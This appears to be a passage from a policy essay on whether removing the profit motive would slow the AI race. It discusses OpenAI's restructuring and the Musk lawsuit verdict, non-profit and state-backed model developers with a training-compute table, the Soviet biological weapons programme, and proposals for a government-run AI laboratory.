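In return, OpenAI could raise money much as other companies do, with no cap on investors' profits. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), about 1,900 times the total donations the non-profit had raised. Chris Coons, a senator from Delaware who supported the non-profit's control, also took it for granted that OpenAI had to compete. He praised the deal for giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete in a rapidly changing market" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

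The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth $130 billion according to KPBS (2025). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion. The stake gives the Foundation money for good causes, but it also creates an altruistic reason to protect the share price, as the Anthropic founders' pledge to charity does. If a long safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 20%, the Foundation would lose about $40 billion. A non-profit that owned no shares would not face this conflict, but it would have much less money.

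Robert Weissman, who leads the consumer group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee's two formal requests for delays, which became public in 2026, weaken that claim, but they don't show that the Foundation would stop a release the company needed to survive.

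OpenAI's founding charter makes a stronger promise: if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company that kept this promise would give up the race when winning was worth most. OpenAI's business must publish the charter as a guide to how it will carry out its mission, but OpenAI has not said publicly how it would decide that a project had met these conditions. Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain.

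### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and order $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's non-profit. OpenAI replied that he was trying to harm a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* in the Los Angeles Times. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

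The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, which would have left him enough time to sue. OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier, and the jurors agreed after less than two hours. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

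The verdict shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a charity to its original purpose. OpenAI changed in stages over six years, and a donor who waits to see where such changes lead may lose the right to sue before they are complete. Enforcement then falls mostly to attorneys general, who in OpenAI's case had already approved the final stage. According to Engadget, the judge was very reluctant to undo what they had agreed to.

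### Who else builds AI without seeking profit

Several public and non-profit groups train large language models, and they publish far more about them than the leading companies do. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders can trace a model's behaviour back to the text it learned from. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group in 2020, has done the same with several smaller models. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project used a French public supercomputer to build BLOOM, released in 2022. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained without material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it.

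Governments with larger ambitions have been less consistent about openness. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute lets anyone download its Falcon models but has released only part of their training data. In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model in 2021 with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but most outside researchers never got to use it. Shanghai's state-backed AI laboratory, however, releases many of its models.

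The table compares some of these projects with two OpenAI models by scale. All the figures except GPT-4's come from a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 0.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 2022 | 0.06 |
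| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 20 (outside estimate) |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | 1.2 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 2025 | 6.3 |

BLOOM matched the scale of GPT-3 two years later. Apertus used about a third as much computation as GPT-4, which came out two and a half years before it. By the time Apertus was released, the largest commercial models had probably used at least ten times as much as GPT-4. Some state-backed laboratories have saved time by building on a company's work. K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi, and Intern-S1, from the Shanghai laboratory, started from models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

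Their safety work varies as much as their openness. The Allen Institute trains its models to refuse harmful requests and publishes the tools it uses to test them. BigScience's licence forbids certain harmful uses, but BigScience has no practical way to enforce the ban against someone who has downloaded the model. The Technology Innovation Institute mainly advised users of Falcon 180B to add their own safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory helped write a framework in 2025 for judging severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and tested a range of models against it.

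Openness can also conflict with safety. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. As a partial solution, EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have worked on removing dangerous biological information from the training data so that the model never learns it.

### Why their caution is hard to judge

A developer whose model is two years behind the best can release it without much danger, since anyone who wants to misuse AI already has something better. It also has no lead to lose by spending another month on tests. When such a developer behaves well, we learn very little about what it would do if its model were among the best.

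These non-profit developers are small because training a leading model costs billions of dollars. A non-profit that wants to compete has to find investors, as OpenAI did, and one that refuses falls behind. A list of today's non-profit developers therefore leaves out OpenAI, which chose to compete. This is a form of selection among organisations, and it could occur even if every founder were equally empathetic.

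OpenAI's early record is the best available test. In February 2019, while still purely a non-profit, it announced GPT-2, then one of the most capable language models, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. This is some evidence that a non-profit at the frontier can be careful. But OpenAI had no product to sell and no investors expecting a return, so it lost little by waiting, and it had already become a capped-profit company by the time it decided to release the full model.

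EleutherAI's early volunteers wanted an open alternative to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through a controlled service. They argued that independent researchers needed such models to study safety, which was reasonable for models of that size. But releasing a more dangerous model for the same reason would defeat another developer's restrictions, even if no one made money from it.

### How states have raced

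The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear case of a race without a profit motive. In 1972, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were among the first countries to sign a treaty banning the development and possession of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to hide a much larger weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

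One motive seems to have been the belief that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed this until he visited former American weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The treaty had no inspections, so each government had to guess what the other was doing, and the American decision to stop could not reassure officials who thought it was a trick. This resembles the two-lab example, in which a lab with a moderate fear of disaster copies what it thinks its rival is doing.

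But fear may not be the whole explanation, because a government that believed its rival had stopped could also see a chance to gain an advantage. In that case, inspections would have helped only if other countries were willing to punish any violations the inspectors found.

The programme also shows how a state can escape the pressures that make companies careful. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. A company in a country with a free press and independent courts would struggle to hide such a leak for 13 years.

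One secret programme in a dictatorship can't show how a public AI laboratory in a democracy would behave. The American decision of 1969 is evidence that a government can abandon a dangerous technology before its rival does. The United States did so partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Both decisions count against the idea that removing the profit motive would end the race, because leaders acted on whether they thought they needed the weapon and what they believed about the other side.

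### Whether governments should build the most advanced AI

Some researchers and politicians want a public laboratory, run by one or more governments, to develop the most advanced AI. Their model is often CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which more than 20 countries own and fund. A public laboratory could delay its work more easily than a company. It does not have to sell shares, so a six-month delay would not dilute its owners or wipe out its employees' savings. It could also give outside researchers access that companies refuse for commercial reasons.

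Supporters of a public laboratory also hope that it would reduce the number of developers in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging five hostile teams into two can remove the danger if nobody knows any team's skill. But if a government added a sixth team and left the other five alone, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%. A public laboratory therefore helps in this model only if it replaces private ones, which would require governments to buy them, merge them or forbid them to train the largest models.

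Rival governments would also have to join or accept similar limits. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. AI developers who will slow down only if others do face a similar deadlock.

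Speed is another difficulty. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, has postponed the start of its research by about nine years, to 2034. Slowness would be an advantage in a laboratory with no rivals, but if companies in other countries kept developing AI, a laboratory that moved at ITER's pace would soon fall too far behind to influence how they build it.

Public ownership does not remove pressure to meet deadlines either. In 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor wanted to postpone the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* because of the cold. NASA managers, anxious about a delayed launch schedule, challenged them. The contractor's managers then overruled their engineers, and seven people died in the launch. A president who has promised voters that the country will lead in AI could put similar pressure on a public laboratory.

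The most serious objection to government ownership is that a government with the only leading AI system could use it for surveillance or war, and no outside company could refuse, the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The character of the person in charge would then matter even more than it does at a company whose founder controls the votes. In an election, the people at risk from AI can vote out a bad leader, which they can't do at a company. But this protects only citizens of democracies that stay democratic, and the limited evidence on who rises in politics and armies gives no reason to expect kinder leaders there.

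Governments could reduce some of these dangers by separating the laboratory from its regulator. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said promoting the industry weakened the commission's oversight, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public AI laboratory would need a regulator that reports to different politicians and can stop a training run. Because fines do little to deter a public body, the regulator might also need the power to remove managers responsible for violations.
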